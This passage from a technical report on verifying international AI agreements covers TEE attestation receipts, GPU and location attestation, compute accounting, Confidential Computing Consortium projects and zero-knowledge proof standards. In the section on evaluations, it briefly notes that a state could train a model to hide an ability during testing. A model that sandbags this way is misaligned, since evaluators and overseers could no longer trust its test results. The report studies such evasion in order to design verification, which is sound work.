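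It would also have to specify the hashing method. Tsyrulnikov offers three, which can give different results for the same model. Only one can also cover accompanying files such as the tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model processes.

### A worked example

Suppose the hash of the model that passed in March begins with 7c1e. In June, A serves the model on a machine whose Intel processor supports TDX, a type of TEE that isolates a whole virtual machine. For simplicity, the processor runs the model without GPUs.

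1. A starts the virtual machine. The processor hashes its initial contents, and as each further layer of software loads, the layer below adds a hash of it to one of four registers.
2. The serving program copies the weights into protected memory and hashes them. The result begins with 7c1e.
3. B sends a nonce. The program creates a signing key that never leaves the TEE, hashes the public half together with the nonce, and gives the result to the processor. The processor signs a statement, called a quote, that contains this value and the registers.
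4. B sends a question. The program answers it and signs a receipt containing the model hash, the hashes of the question and answer, the nonce, the register values and a hash of the quote.
5. The Verifier checks the quote against Intel's certificates and confirms that it vouches for the key that signed the receipt. It compares the registers with the reference values for the program that both states have read, and the model hash with the one from March. It also checks that the firmware is up to date and that debug mode, which would let A's host software read the virtual machine's memory, is off.
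6. The Verifier signs a result and sends it to B's treaty office.

The fifth step needs an extra check because AIR requires only the TDX measurements that describe the platform. The measurements that identify the serving program are normally in the last two registers, which are optional. A could send a correctly formed receipt without them, so B's Verifier must reject any receipt that leaves them out.

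Services typically obtain the quote once, at start-up, and Tsyrulnikov warns that a receipt linked to such a quote does not show when the machine produced a particular answer. B reduces this problem by requiring its own nonce in both the quote and the receipt.

If every check passes, B knows that:

- a processor that Intel vouches for signed the quote after B sent its nonce;
- the virtual machine had loaded the program that both states have read, on acceptable firmware;
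- that program reported the March hash and signed this answer to this question.

From these facts and its own reading of the code, B can conclude that the March model produced the answer, provided nobody has broken the TEE. B does not know:

- what A's other machines are running, or what this one will run tomorrow;
- what data A trained the model on, since a hash reveals nothing about where a file came from;
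- whether the serving program does something that B's reviewers missed;
- whether the model is safe, which depends on how good the March tests were.

An unaltered program can still do something B would object to. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, describes a user who runs an AI assistant inside an Amazon TEE and uses attestation to confirm that it is the intended program. The assistant still sends the user's prompts to Anthropic, because the model it uses runs outside the TEE. A serving program in state A that forwarded some requests to an unapproved model elsewhere would also pass every check on its hash.

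B might try to learn about A's other traffic by asking for all of June's receipts. B could not use the nonces to date these receipts because it did not issue them, and the serving program supplies the times the receipts state. B also could not tell whether A had withheld any. Receipts carry sequence numbers, but the count restarts whenever the program does, and an unbroken series may still be missing its last receipts. A public log could record when each receipt arrived, but it would not reveal receipts that A never submitted. Tsyrulnikov leaves the task of ensuring that the set is complete to rules outside the format, such as making submission compulsory or having users' software require proof that the log contains the receipt.

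### When the model runs on GPUs

Most of a large model's computation runs on GPUs, but an AIR receipt covers only the CPU. Tsyrulnikov forbids presenting a receipt as evidence that a GPU was in confidential mode.

Engineers at Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia have drafted a result format that covers both kinds of chip (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026, *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*). A Verifier reports separately on the Intel processor, the virtual machine's operating system and the Nvidia GPUs, then gives an overall status. The current preference is to set that status to that of the weakest component.

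One field records whether all the components are provably bound to each other. Its value can be "true", "false" or "unknown". Without that binding, A could combine a good report on one machine's processor with one on another machine's GPU, so B's policy should treat "unknown" as a failure.

The processor's part of the result includes the registers, the debug setting, any relevant Intel security advisories and an identifier for the physical platform. B could use the identifier to tell ten machines from one machine reporting ten times, though A might object that the identifier also lets B track individual machines. The GPU's part records whether the signature and certificates were valid, whether the nonce matched, and whether the Verifier fetched Nvidia's reference values. It also lists which measured parts matched those values, which did not, and which had no reference value.

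The fields for the processor and operating system do not identify an AI model. A serving program could put the model's hash in a field meant for data generated inside the TEE, but the two states would have to agree on how. They would also need to remove some commercial details, because Kostal and colleagues wrote the format for Microsoft's Azure cloud. For example, one field reports whether the virtual machine meets Microsoft's compliance baseline.

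A more serious limitation is the assumption that GPUs do not share confidential data directly over links such as Nvidia's NVLink. Gloria Z points out that frontier models are too large for a single TEE and typically run on several GPUs. Those GPUs constantly exchange intermediate results. Sending them through the main processor instead would be much slower, so the format does not yet suit the models an agreement would be most likely to cover.

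The format also assumes that the set of components never changes. Its results hold only for the moment the machine collected the evidence, and A would have to attest the machine again after adding a GPU.

The IETF group is working on a more general component, a draft on attesting devices, such as GPUs, that an operator assigns to a TEE. Kathleen Moriarty asked the group in July 2026 whether to adopt it, and by the end of October it was a working group document, according to the IETF's list. Tsyrulnikov suggests pairing the draft with a future version of the receipt.

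### Which evaluation A ran

AIR has no claim for a test score. One of its security modes is called "evaluation", but this means that the program is running as a trial or demonstration.

The two states could define the missing claims themselves. In March, an evaluation program in a TEE could sign a token containing the hash of the model, the hash of the test questions, the settings and the score. RFC 9711 already permits such a token.

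The settings matter because a model may pass a test under one set of instructions and fail it under another. Tsyrulnikov lists several additions for a possible later version, including the settings that control randomness in the model's answers and separate hashes for its standing instructions, the documents it retrieved and its use of tools. B would have to rely on the program to report the settings accurately. B generally could not confirm them by repeating the test, because GPUs in ordinary use do not give exactly the same output each time.

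An attested score would show that a particular model got that score on a particular test. A could still have trained the model on the test questions, or trained it to hide an ability during testing, and neither the hash nor the score would reveal this.

Some drafts try to document how a model was made. An individual IETF draft defines claims about the integrity of a model's parameters and the provenance of its training data. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a chain of signed evidence from the training data to each answer. The chain includes a check on quantization, which could help B connect a converted model to the one that passed in March. Sharif's draft was due to expire in October 2026.

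Such records would make it harder for A to change its account of the training later, but they would not show that the account was complete when A made it. If A also trained the model on a secret set of weapons data and left it out of the record, B could not detect the omission from the hash of the finished model.

### Where the chips are

Location is the only one of the four claims for which the IETF group has adopted purpose-built documents. *Geographic Attestation Results* (Richardson, 2026) describes how a Verifier would report a machine's location. The group adopted the draft in autumn 2026, and the details here come from Richardson's September text.

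RFC 9711 has a claim for latitude and longitude. Richardson considers it suitable for evidence but not for results, because a Relying Party usually needs to know only whether a machine is somewhere acceptable, and coordinates reveal more than that. The result can instead give a country, a subdivision such as a state or province, and a city. Further optional fields give the floor, room, hallway, cabinet and position in the rack.

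A rule that chips must stay in state A would need only the country field. If the rule required them to stay in monitored sites, B could use a field that reports that a machine is near something B already knows about. A result could then place a chip at declared site 14, for example, without giving coordinates. But the September text was unfinished. Its room and hallway fields had the same numeric label, so software reading the compact binary version could not have told them apart.

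A location result is only as reliable as the Verifier's method, which Richardson deliberately leaves unspecified. An attacker can fake or jam the signals used for satellite positioning, the obvious method, and those signals may not reach inside a data centre.

Timing is harder to fake. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so the time a machine takes to reply sets a limit on its distance:

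distance ≤ 200,000 km/s × round-trip time ÷ 2

If B has a trusted server at a known place and a chip in state A replies to it in one millisecond, the chip is at most 100 kilometres away. A can delay the reply but cannot make light travel faster. Each millisecond the chip spends computing a signature adds 100 kilometres to the limit, so this method is better for confirming which country a chip is in than which building. It also works only if A cannot copy the chip's signing key to a machine closer to B's server.

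The second adopted document covers evidence of location. Its presenters told the IETF's March 2026 meeting that their draft covers how to get the evidence, while Richardson's covers how to encode the result. In the IETF's May 2026 text, a machine can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it is in a permitted area without disclosing its precise coordinates. But the proof doesn't show that the coordinates are true, so if A has fed the machine a false satellite signal, the machine will produce a valid proof of a false location.

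Richardson also describes a procedure that resembles arms inspection. An auditor takes a tablet to the machine, photographs the machine, and notes its serial number and place in the rack. The auditor then plugs a cable into the machine and sends a nonce. The machine returns a token signed with its attestation key, and the auditor checks the key against the one listed in the work order. An endorsing agency uses this record to sign a statement of the machine's location. The statement can remain valid for months.

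The main danger is what Richardson calls the "Sock-Puppet" attack, in which the machine in front of the auditor is a dummy secretly wired to the real one elsewhere. Asking the machine to flash its lights in a pattern may help, but detecting the attack requires a physical examination. A could also move the machine the day after the visit. B could guard against that by combining visits with timing checks, since a chip that had moved far away would take longer to reply.

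### From one machine to a whole programme

A limit on training computation applies to many machines over weeks or months, whereas an attestation describes one computing environment at one moment. Suppose A has agreed to keep every training run below 5 × 10^25 operations. It then trains a model for 90 days on 20,000 AI chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second and averaging 40% of that speed:

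20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 operations

The run breaks the limit. But if A enrols only 15,000 of the chips in the verification system and doesn't disclose the rest, the reports add up to about 4.7 × 10^25, which is within the limit. Every report is true and every signature is valid, so B can't catch A without a complete list of the chips from some other source.

Even with a complete list, B would still need evidence for the whole 90 days. If each server holds eight chips, hourly reports would produce 5.4 million attestations. Software can process that many, but A could use the machines for something else between reports. RFC 9711 has optional claims for how long a machine has been running and how often it has started up, so B could detect a restart but not learn what the machine ran before it. A counter of operations that A could not reset would be more useful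 to B. The nearest claims in an AIR receipt are running time and peak memory, but the program reports these itself and B has no other evidence for them.

A could also split the work into two declared runs of 3.1 × 10^25 operations, with the second starting from the weights that the first produced. Each run would be legal by itself. To detect this, B would need a chain of attestations, each giving the hash of the weights at the beginning and end of a period and the number of operations in between. B could then trace the finished model back to its random starting weights and add up the operations. Tsyrulnikov suggests something similar for conversations, with each receipt containing a hash of the one before. The negotiators would still have to decide whether the total includes abandoned experiments and the computing that other models used to generate training data.

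Measurements from outside the machines could expose false totals. A participant on the IETF group's mailing list suggested extending Richardson's draft with claims that Verifiers and auditors would produce about energy consumption and cooling. If a site used far more electricity than its reported work could explain, B would have a reason to investigate.

None of these methods would reveal a hidden data centre, but manufacturers' records could provide a partial check. A manufacturer that certifies a key for each chip can keep a list of every chip able to attest. B could compare that list and sales records with the chips A has declared, and ask about any missing from the declaration. The comparison would not cover chips without such keys, chips A makes itself, or chips A obtains secretly through buyers in other countries.

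## What does the Confidential Computing Consortium produce, and how mature is its code?

The formats described so far help state B only if A's machines run software that produces them and B has software that checks them. The IETF doesn't write such software, but the Confidential Computing Consortium hosts some of it. The consortium is mainly a way for technology companies to pool money. Under its charter, in the Linux Foundation's *The Confidential Computing Consortium Fund Directed Fund Participation Agreement*, its purpose is to "raise, budget and spend funds" for open-source and open-standards projects in this field. Each project runs under its own technical charter.

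The consortium's charter allows it to develop specifications and set up programmes to test products for conformance. However, it is not a formal standards body, and members take ideas for standards to other organisations. For example, one of its interest groups works on tying identities to attestation for programs that run in many copies. The results go into an IETF draft by engineers from JPMorgan Chase, Arm and the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT. The consortium's own documents are guidance, including white papers, replies to government consultations, and "blueprints" that explain how to build one kind of system, such as a clean room where competitors analyse pooled data. A treaty could borrow definitions from these documents but could not require a machine to conform to them.

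The Confidential Computing Consortium's priorities are commercial. Its *Welcome to the October 2026 Newsletter* (2026) lists the four "strategic pillars" it announced in July: agentic AI (AI systems that act on a user's behalf); digital sovereignty (control by a state or company over its own data); work with regulators and standards bodies; and education, research and training. Arms control is not among them, but in May the consortium's executive director, Mike Bursell, reported on a San Francisco workshop about verifying AI development, where confidential computing came up as a way to audit AI at several stages.

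### Which products count as confidential computing?

The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) defines confidential computing as protecting data in use by computing in a hardware-based, attested TEE. The word "attested" excludes a machine that encrypts its memory but whose state nobody checks. The paper describes three levels of adoption, and only the third would let B find out which model A is running.

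At level 1, A moves its serving program, unchanged, into a virtual machine that the processor isolates from the rest of the computer. Nobody requests evidence from the machine, so B learns nothing, and by the consortium's definition this is not yet confidential computing.

At level 2, a Verifier checks the virtual machine before another system gives it data or keys. But the evidence covers only the virtual machine's image and the hardware, not the applications inside. Many machines may report identical measurements while running different programs, and an administrator can log in remotely and make changes afterwards. B could confirm that A had started an approved operating system, but not which serving program or model was running on it.

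At level 3, the virtual machine also measures the application. It runs only that application and a few necessary tools, and it allows no remote logins. The paper presents this as the baseline organisations should aim for, not an advanced option. Operators must restrict logs and other monitoring data that could leak secrets, which makes faults harder to diagnose. The measurements mostly describe the machine at launch, so attestation would not detect an attack that succeeds after launch.

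A product sold as "confidential" might therefore be at any of the three levels, so an agreement would have to state the properties it needs.

At every level, customers also depend on the physical security of the data centre. In late 2025, the consortium's technical council, which coordinates its projects, noticed that its documents might not make this clear. The council planned to explain better that the cloud provider remains responsible for physical security, according to the Confidential Computing Consortium's *Welcome to the November 2025 Newsletter* (2025). Under an AI agreement, the cloud provider would be A or a company that A controls.

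### The projects and what each would do

Seven of the consortium's projects could have a place in the check on A's model.

| Project | Possible use in the agreement | Signs of maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Veraison | Parts for building B's Verifier | 202 contributors from 55 organisations |
| Certifier Framework | Applying one policy to programs on different makers' hardware | Progress report in August 2026, without figures in the newsletter |
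| Gramine | Running ordinary Linux programs in a TEE | Broad production use; the version for Intel TDX is not ready for production |
| Open Enclave SDK | Writing programs that run in a TEE | Version 0.19.15; a release every six months; 225 contributors to date |
| COCONUT-SVSM | Protecting keys and measurements from the virtual machine's own operating system | Monthly development releases; 116 contributors from 35 organisations |
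| SPDM-RS | Authenticating devices such as GPUs | Supports all of SPDM 1.4, including quantum-resistant methods |
| dstack | Deploying applications in TEEs | Supports AMD SEV-SNP, Google Cloud, AWS Nitro and Nvidia Blackwell GPUs; stable version 0.6 still to come |

The contributor counts for Veraison and COCONUT-SVSM come from the Linux Foundation's *Confidential Computing Consortium (CCC)* page. The other details come from the projects' 2026 reports to the consortium.

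SPDM-RS is software for securing the connections inside the server. It implements SPDM, a protocol from the industry standards body DMTF that lets a processor check a device before trusting it. The processor sends a challenge, the device signs it together with measurements of its firmware, and the two set up an encrypted session. A's processor could use this to confirm that it is connected to a genuine accelerator. SPDM-RS is written in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. Its developers have tested it against libspdm, DMTF's own implementation, and the two work together. It supports two quantum-resistant methods, ML-DSA and ML-KEM. Anthropic's Claude found new attacks on them in November, so B would want to be able to replace them.

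SPDM-RS is also used when an operator moves a running virtual machine from one Intel host to another. SPDM secures the session in which the hosts exchange the keys for the move. Open Enclave has added support for checking attestation claims about such moves. Cloud companies need these moves for maintenance, but they could complicate inspections, because a virtual machine that B had located at site 14 could be somewhere else an hour later. An agreement would have to ban them or require fresh attestation after each one.

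COCONUT-SVSM runs inside the same protected virtual machine as the operating system but with higher privileges. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Current Projects* page describes it as an implementation of a "Secure VM Service Module". Such a module can provide a virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip that records what a computer loads. The module could keep that record out of reach of an attacker who took over the operating system. The project is still working on storage that would let a virtual TPM keep its state. It also needs changes to KVM and QEMU, the open-source programs that run virtual machines on Linux, which the consortium does not control.

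Gramine places a thin layer between an ordinary Linux program and the TEE, so developers don't have to rewrite the program. Its mature version uses Intel SGX, which isolates a single program. Intel has announced that its Diamond Rapids processors will be the last to support SGX, with security updates continuing into the early 2030s. Gramine-TDX moves much of the same code to TDX, which isolates whole virtual machines. B's reviewers have to read all the code inside the TEE, and Gramine-TDX would put much less there than a general-purpose operating system does. But it was still unfinished in October 2026, when Mona Vij of Intel asked the consortium for money to bring it to production quality.

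dstack comes closest to what an AI data centre needs because it already supports recent GPUs. Its activity on the code-sharing site GitHub roughly doubled in a year, and a change in how it handles interrupts made some programs that read and write a lot of data up to 2.8 times faster. The technical council's chair called it the consortium's newest and most popular project. Such rapid change is good for customers but gives treaty reviewers a moving target.

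B would also need a Verifier. Veraison provides components for building an "Attestation Verification Service" (Confidential Computing Consortium, *The CCC Welcomes the Veraison Project*, 2022). The Certifier Framework combines a programming interface for the attested program with a server that evaluates policy, so an organisation can handle attestations from several makers' chips the same way. The two states could use that server to run their common policy.

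Trustee is an alternative to Veraison from outside the consortium. It is part of Confidential Containers, a project that Red Hat, Intel, IBM and others started in 2021. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which is also part of the Linux Foundation, now hosts the project and has classed it as incubating since July 2026. According to CNCF (2026), Confidential Containers lets organisations run sensitive programs on infrastructure whose operator cannot read the data. The consortium's *3 Degrees* paper gives it as the example for level 3, so by the consortium's account some of the most useful code is outside it. Confidential Containers measures an application's container image and settings before starting it, and can keep the container encrypted, which A would value if the container held its model.

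### How much the figures prove

A version number below 1.0, as with Open Enclave and dstack, often means developers still expect to change how other software connects to theirs. It does not show that the code is bad. The consortium's own labels are not much more informative. Its *Project Progression Policy* does not require projects in the "incubation" stage to be ready for production. To "graduate", a project must document successful production use by at least two independent organisations and win two-thirds of the technical council's votes. Open Enclave is not seeking graduation.

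At each annual review, a representative of the project presents what has changed, and the council considers the project's stage, budget, software licences and progress towards a security badge. This is not a security review, so B would learn whether people are still working on the code, but not whether it is safe to rely on against A.

Contributor counts can also mislead. The Linux Foundation's page lists 14 contributors for Open Enclave, while the project's own review lists 225. The same page estimates the value of Gramine's code at $0, even though companies run it in production. Counts may also include people who have since left. Enarx, which runs one program unmodified on several kinds of TEE, has had 518 contributors from 167 organisations, but the consortium's April newsletter names only one maintainer.

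The consortium does not fully know who uses its code either. In August 2026 Bursell asked members to report which projects they use in products, because parts of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act were about to take effect and the consortium had to decide which projects the law would cover. The Linux Foundation can act as "steward" for those projects and deal with the authorities on their behalf. For B, a list of products that depend on a project would be better evidence of maturity than a count of contributors, because a company that sells such a product has a reason to fix the project's faults.

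In mid-2026 the consortium's technical council moved Keystone, a framework for building TEEs on processors with the open RISC-V instruction set, to "emeritus" status, which ends active development. Keystone would have interested states that distrust each other's chip makers, because outsiders can study an open design more easily than a proprietary one. Those states would still have had to establish that the factory built the chip as designed. The archived code remains available, and the consortium says a new community could revive the project, but a verification regime built on Keystone would now have to find its own maintainers.

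### A draft standard for continuous checking

B still faces the risk that A changes the machine after it attests. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) proposes repeating the checks for as long as a program runs, by default every 60 seconds. The draft, version 0.9.6, is dated May 2026 and came out for public review on 16 July.

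The draft's authors come from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, and from two companies, Fr0ntierX and Invary. MITRE (2026) also names the University of Kansas as a collaborator. The Confidential Computing Consortium's July newsletter invited comments on the draft, which may make it look like the consortium's own work, but MITRE convened the working group, and the consortium's *Committees* page does not list the group. The working group still has close ties to the consortium. Jens Albers of Fr0ntierX, one of the draft's authors, won a seat on the consortium's board in November 2025, and Invary joined the consortium in February 2026.

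The draft builds on the IETF architecture and divides evidence into three layers. The first covers the hardware and firmware, and the second covers the loaded software. The third covers what the machine does while running, including changes to the core of the operating system, new processes and outgoing network connections. The machine fails overall if any layer in use fails. While operators are still learning what is normal, unusual behaviour can produce an alert instead of a failure.

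Spina and colleagues place the program that appraises the evidence inside the TEE, or beside it in the same protected hardware. B receives a signed result, while the detailed evidence stays on A's machine, which suits A because it does not want B to see its firmware in detail. Each result carries a higher number than the last, so A cannot replay an old one. If results stop arriving for too long, the machine loses its trusted status. B would have to rely on an appraisal made in A's building, so it would want proof of which rules the appraiser used. The draft recommends including a hash of those rules in the evidence.

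One of its ideas would transfer well to a treaty. The platform's vendor sets the expected values for the operating system and monitoring tools, and the customer cannot override them, even with valid administrator credentials. Under a treaty, a joint body could take the vendor's role and A the customer's. A could still update its other software but could not approve a modified kernel.

The runtime layer could also help detect a serving program that forwards requests to an unapproved model elsewhere, because monitoring could flag a connection to an address not on the approved list. But the monitoring does not inspect traffic on approved connections, so A could hide the requests there.

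In the earlier example of 20,000 chips in 2,500 servers, continuous checking with one result per server every minute would produce 324 million results over 90 days, compared with 5.4 million with hourly reports. The minute-by-minute checks mainly cover the third layer. Machines collect evidence about loaded software when they start up or when containers start or stop, so B could not assume that each new result meant a fresh check of the model's weights.

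The draft's method for checking weights would not satisfy B without changes. Spina and colleagues note that weight files can exceed 100 gigabytes and consider hashing them at start-up too slow. They rely instead on authenticated encryption, in which decryption fails if anyone has altered the encrypted file. A company that encrypted its own model knows what the file contains, but B does not, because A holds the key and could have encrypted any model. The draft also records a digest of the encrypted file, but the digest would change if A encrypted the same weights again with a new key. The two states could instead require a hash of the decrypted weights. At an assumed two gigabytes per second, hashing 100 gigabytes would take 50 seconds, which an inspection regime could tolerate.

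The draft is incomplete for large AI systems. Its section on GPUs gives guidance rather than requirements, recommending a separate report from every GPU and a way to tie each report to the main processor's. The draft lists training across many machines, the move to CoRIM (the IETF's unfinished format for reference values), and an open-source reference implementation as future work.

The draft also relies on the cloud provider's security staff to prevent physical attacks, such as opening a chip and probing it. In an AI agreement, those staff would work for A, so B could adopt the three layers and the signed results but would need its own defences against tampering.

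MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* gives 31 August 2026 as the closing date for comments, and the working group plans to revise the text in response to them. Until a final version and working code exist, negotiators can use the draft as a list of design options but should not cite it as a specification.

### Talks on a common vocabulary

The Open Compute Project (OCP), where companies share designs for data-centre hardware, also works on attestation. If the OCP and the Consortium use the same words differently, parts built to their documents may not work together.

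After talks at OCP's 2026 summit, the Confidential Computing Consortium reported in October that it was exploring closer cooperation on attestation standards. Further talks are to cover terminology, differences in approach, and compatibility. The talks have not yet produced an agreed text, and the report came from the consortium's outreach committee, which handles publicity, not from its technical council. The consortium also plans to update its terminology paper to cover GPUs and systems that combine several TEEs. Two states drafting a treaty in the meantime should define each term in the treaty itself.

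### What a regime could take, and who would pay

Any change to the code that A's machines measure changes its hash. Before A installed an update, both states would have to review it, and B would have to add the new hash to its reference values. They would do this 12 times a year if they followed every COCONUT-SVSM development release. Freezing one version for years would leave A's machines running code with known security holes, and A would object because those holes would expose its models too.

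The practical solution is to maintain a fork, which is a separate copy of the code. The fork would have its own team, who would add security fixes and little else. COCONUT-SVSM, Gramine-TDX and dstack would all need one, because they run on A's machines and are still changing quickly. The regime would also have to finish Gramine-TDX or wait for someone else to do so.

B could use Veraison's components mostly unchanged, because B can modify a Verifier it runs for itself without A's approval. It would have to add support for the treaty's own claims and policy. A Verifier that both states relied on would need a fork like the others. SPDM-RS is the best candidate among the code for A's side. It implements a published standard and works with a second implementation, so the regime would have an alternative if SPDM-RS's developers stopped work. The states would still have to agree on a version and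 have someone examine it. Plain Gramine and Open Enclave are less useful for an agreement that measures whole virtual machines.

The consortium cannot pay for much of this. Its policy allows each project up to $7,500 a year for test hardware and software. Its research grants for 2026 came to $91,000, split between Durham University and Indiana University. For some years it had been spending a surplus built up during the Covid pandemic, and in late 2025 its board approved a smaller budget for 2026. The technical council had just chosen to fund programme management for Veraison and a security audit for SPDM, and warned that it might have to reconsider both.

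Even modest support for a project can be slow to arrive. Veraison received the most votes when the council chose projects to fund in 2025, but early in 2026 the council postponed the matter to another meeting, according to the Consortium's minutes. In October 2026 Thore Sommer of Veraison was still describing its need for infrastructure, project management and mentoring. The board was considering that request along with one for Gramine-TDX.

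Most of the labour comes from companies that assign engineers to projects they need. Intel staff represent Gramine-TDX, and the head of dstack's annual review works at Phala, a company that sells confidential computing. These companies have little reason to maintain an old version for two governments, or to defend against attacks by the machines' owners, so the governments would have to pay for that work. A team of ten engineers at an assumed $300,000 each would cost $3 million a year. That is 400 times the consortium's annual test allowance for one project, but small compared with the cost of an AI data centre. If A alone paid the team, B would have reason to doubt the team's fixes, so the states should share the cost and each keep its own reviewers.

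Providing people for the consortium's governance, risk and compliance group would be a cheaper contribution. The group has published three patterns for managing attested systems, including one on governing Verifiers, and JPMorgan Chase already uses them to develop internal controls. The group also wants to write patterns for confidential AI training and for running AI models. An agreement could use these directly, but the group's chair, Mark Novak of JPMorgan Chase, told the technical council in mid-2026 that too few people were taking part.

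## What has ZKProof specified, and where is zero-knowledge standardization now happening?

ZKProof has not yet approved a specification. It has an approval procedure, and working groups for some parts of a proof system, but two of its drafts have moved to a research group linked to the IETF. NIST, the US standards institute, and the international standards bodies ISO and IEC also work on zero-knowledge proofs. None of these organizations has written the document state B needs most, a standard for expressing and proving a claim about a neural network.

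### A proof small enough to check by hand

Claus Schnorr published one of the simplest zero-knowledge proofs in 1989. It lets one party, A, show another, B, that it knows a secret number without revealing it. In this example, they work modulo 23, which means they keep only the remainder after dividing each result by 23. The powers of 2 then cycle through 11 values (2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12 and 1), so exponents work modulo 11.

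A's secret is x = 7. A computes 2^7 = 128, publishes the remainder, y = 13, and must now prove that it knows x.

1. A picks a second secret number at random, k = 3, and sends B the commitment 2^3 = 8. Cryptographers call k a nonce, but unlike the nonces in attestation it stays secret.
2. B sends a random challenge, c = 4.
3. A sends the response s = k + c × x = 3 + 4 × 7 = 31, which is 9 modulo 11.
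4. B checks that 2^s equals the commitment times y^c. On the left, 2^9 = 512, which leaves 6. On the right, 8 × 13^4 = 228,488, which also leaves 6.

The two sides match because 2^(k + cx) = 2^k × (2^x)^c.

ISO/IEC's *Guidelines on privacy preservation based on zero-knowledge proofs* (2026) defines the properties a zero-knowledge proof needs. The first is completeness, which means that the proof almost always succeeds if the statement is true and both sides follow the rules. Here the algebra guarantees that it always succeeds.

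Soundness means that a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of convincing anyone of a false statement. Suppose A does not know x but guesses that B will send the challenge 4. A can choose the response 9 first and then calculate the commitment that makes the two sides match, which is 8. If B sends 5 instead, A cannot work out the right response without x. There are 11 possible challenges, so this works one time in 11. A could also find x in this toy version by trying every exponent. Real systems use groups with about 10^77 elements, where neither guessing nor searching is practical.

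To answer both challenges, A would have to know the secret. With the commitment 8, the correct responses to challenges 4 and 5 are 9 and 5. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives x = 5 − 9 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. A must never use the same k twice, because B could then do this subtraction and learn the secret.

The last property, zero knowledge, means that B learns nothing except that the statement is true. B could have written the whole conversation alone, by choosing the challenge 4 and the response 9 and then calculating the commitment 8, so the conversation cannot contain A's secret. This argument assumes that B chooses the challenge at random.

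### Replacing the challenger with a hash

The interactive version has two drawbacks for a treaty. B must take part in every proof, and the proof convinces only B. Because B could have forged the record of a proof, a third party settling a later dispute between A and B couldn't rely on it.

The Fiat-Shamir transformation, which Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir introduced in 1986, solves both problems. A calculates the challenge itself by hashing the statement together with its commitment, then sends B the commitment and the response in one message. B recalculates the hash and makes the usual check. A cannot choose a commitment to suit a challenge it has prepared for, because changing the commitment changes the challenge. Anyone, including a dispute panel, can check the result.

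But A can now guess in private. In the toy version, it could try different commitments until the hash gave the challenge it had prepared for, which would take about 11 attempts. Real systems have so many possible challenges that no feasible amount of computing would be enough.

The details are easy to get wrong, and mistakes have caused serious vulnerabilities in deployed software. *Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Orrù and Yun, 2026) requires the hash to cover a session identifier, then the full statement, then every message the prover has sent so far. In a proof with several rounds, each new challenge depends on all the earlier messages.

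If the hash leaves out part of the statement being proved, a prover may be able to forge a proof. In one of Orrù and Yun's examples, A wants to prove that two public values come from the same secret. If the hash covers only the commitments, A can finish the proof first and then work backwards to two public values that fit it, although no single secret produces both. In B's check on A's model, the statement would contain the March hash, B's question and A's answer. If the software hashed the statement without the answer, A might be able to find a false answer that fits a finished proof.

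The session identifier names the proof system and the purpose of the proof, so that A cannot reuse a proof made for something else. It can also include a date or similar information to prevent replays, and B could require it to include a number that B chooses. The fields need clear boundaries. If software joined the digits without a separator, site 1, inspection 22 and site 12, inspection 2 would both become "122", and the same proof would be valid for both.

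### The five parts of a SNARK

A Schnorr proof establishes one fact about one secret, so proving that a whole program ran correctly requires a SNARK. According to *Show Me You Comply… Without Showing Me Anything* (2025), systems from the last decade have reduced proof sizes to kilobytes and verification times to milliseconds. ZKProof divides a SNARK into five modules, each of which could have its own specification.

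A model with a single weight is enough to show what they do. The model multiplies its input by the weight and adds 2. A claims that the input 5 gives the output 17, and keeps the weight, 3, secret. (B could solve this equation for the weight, but a real model has billions of weights.)

The first module is the constraint system, which turns the program into equations. ZKProof has chosen a type called Plonkish, named after Plonk, a widely used SNARK. A Plonkish system arranges the calculation in a table and sets a rule for each row.

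| Row | Left | Right | Output | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 15 | Left × right = output |
| 2 | 15 | 2 | 17 | Left + right = output |

One more rule requires the output of row 1 to equal the left value of row 2. If every rule holds, A did the calculation correctly.

The second module optimises the table. Here it could merge the two rows into one with the rule "left × right + extra = output". Fewer rows mean less work for A, but the shorter table must mean the same as the original, or A will prove something other than what B asked.

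The third module, the interactive oracle proof, saves B from checking every row. A converts each column into a polynomial whose values at certain points are the entries in that column. The rules for all the rows then become equations between polynomials, and B tests them at a random point. This works because two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than one million points. If B picks from about 10^77 points, a false equation has about a one in 10^71 chance of passing. The "oracle" is an imaginary box that holds A's polynomials, so A cannot change them after seeing which point B picked.

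Polynomial commitments, the fourth module, replace the imaginary box with cryptography. A sends a short commitment to each polynomial and later proves the committed polynomial's value at B's point. The choice of method matters to rival states because some methods need a setup in which someone generates a secret number, derives public parameters from it and then destroys it. Anyone who kept the number could forge proofs. A and B would have to either choose a method that needs no setup or run the setup jointly, so that a forger would need both states' shares of the secret.

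The fifth module removes the interaction, normally with the Fiat-Shamir transformation.

| Module | ZKProof working group |
|---|---|
| Constraint system | Plonkish group |
| Optimising system | None; ZKProof calls a group "conceivable" |
| Interactive oracle proof | None; ZKProof calls a group "conceivable" |
| Polynomial commitments | The Oracle Compiler group covers how to combine an oracle proof with any commitment method; each method would need its own group |
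| Non-interactive compiler | Fiat-Shamir group |

A further group works on sigma protocols, the family of three-message proofs to which Schnorr's belongs.

If researchers broke one commitment method, the modular plan would let a regime replace that module and keep the rest. But B needs all five modules and a specification of how they fit together, because combining sound modules can still produce an unsound system. When Mary Maller presented the plan, she expected it to take several working groups many years (ZKProof, 2023).

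Until recently, every security analysis of Plonk treated the hash function as perfectly random, an idealisation that other work has shown to be especially problematic for proof systems. *Plonk Without Random Oracles* (Fuchsbauer and Sefranek, 2026) replaces this idealisation with a more specific assumption about the hash function and the commitment method.

### From an abstract to an approved specification

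Since 2023, a Standards Committee has overseen ZKProof's specifications. ZKProof describes the path to approval as follows:

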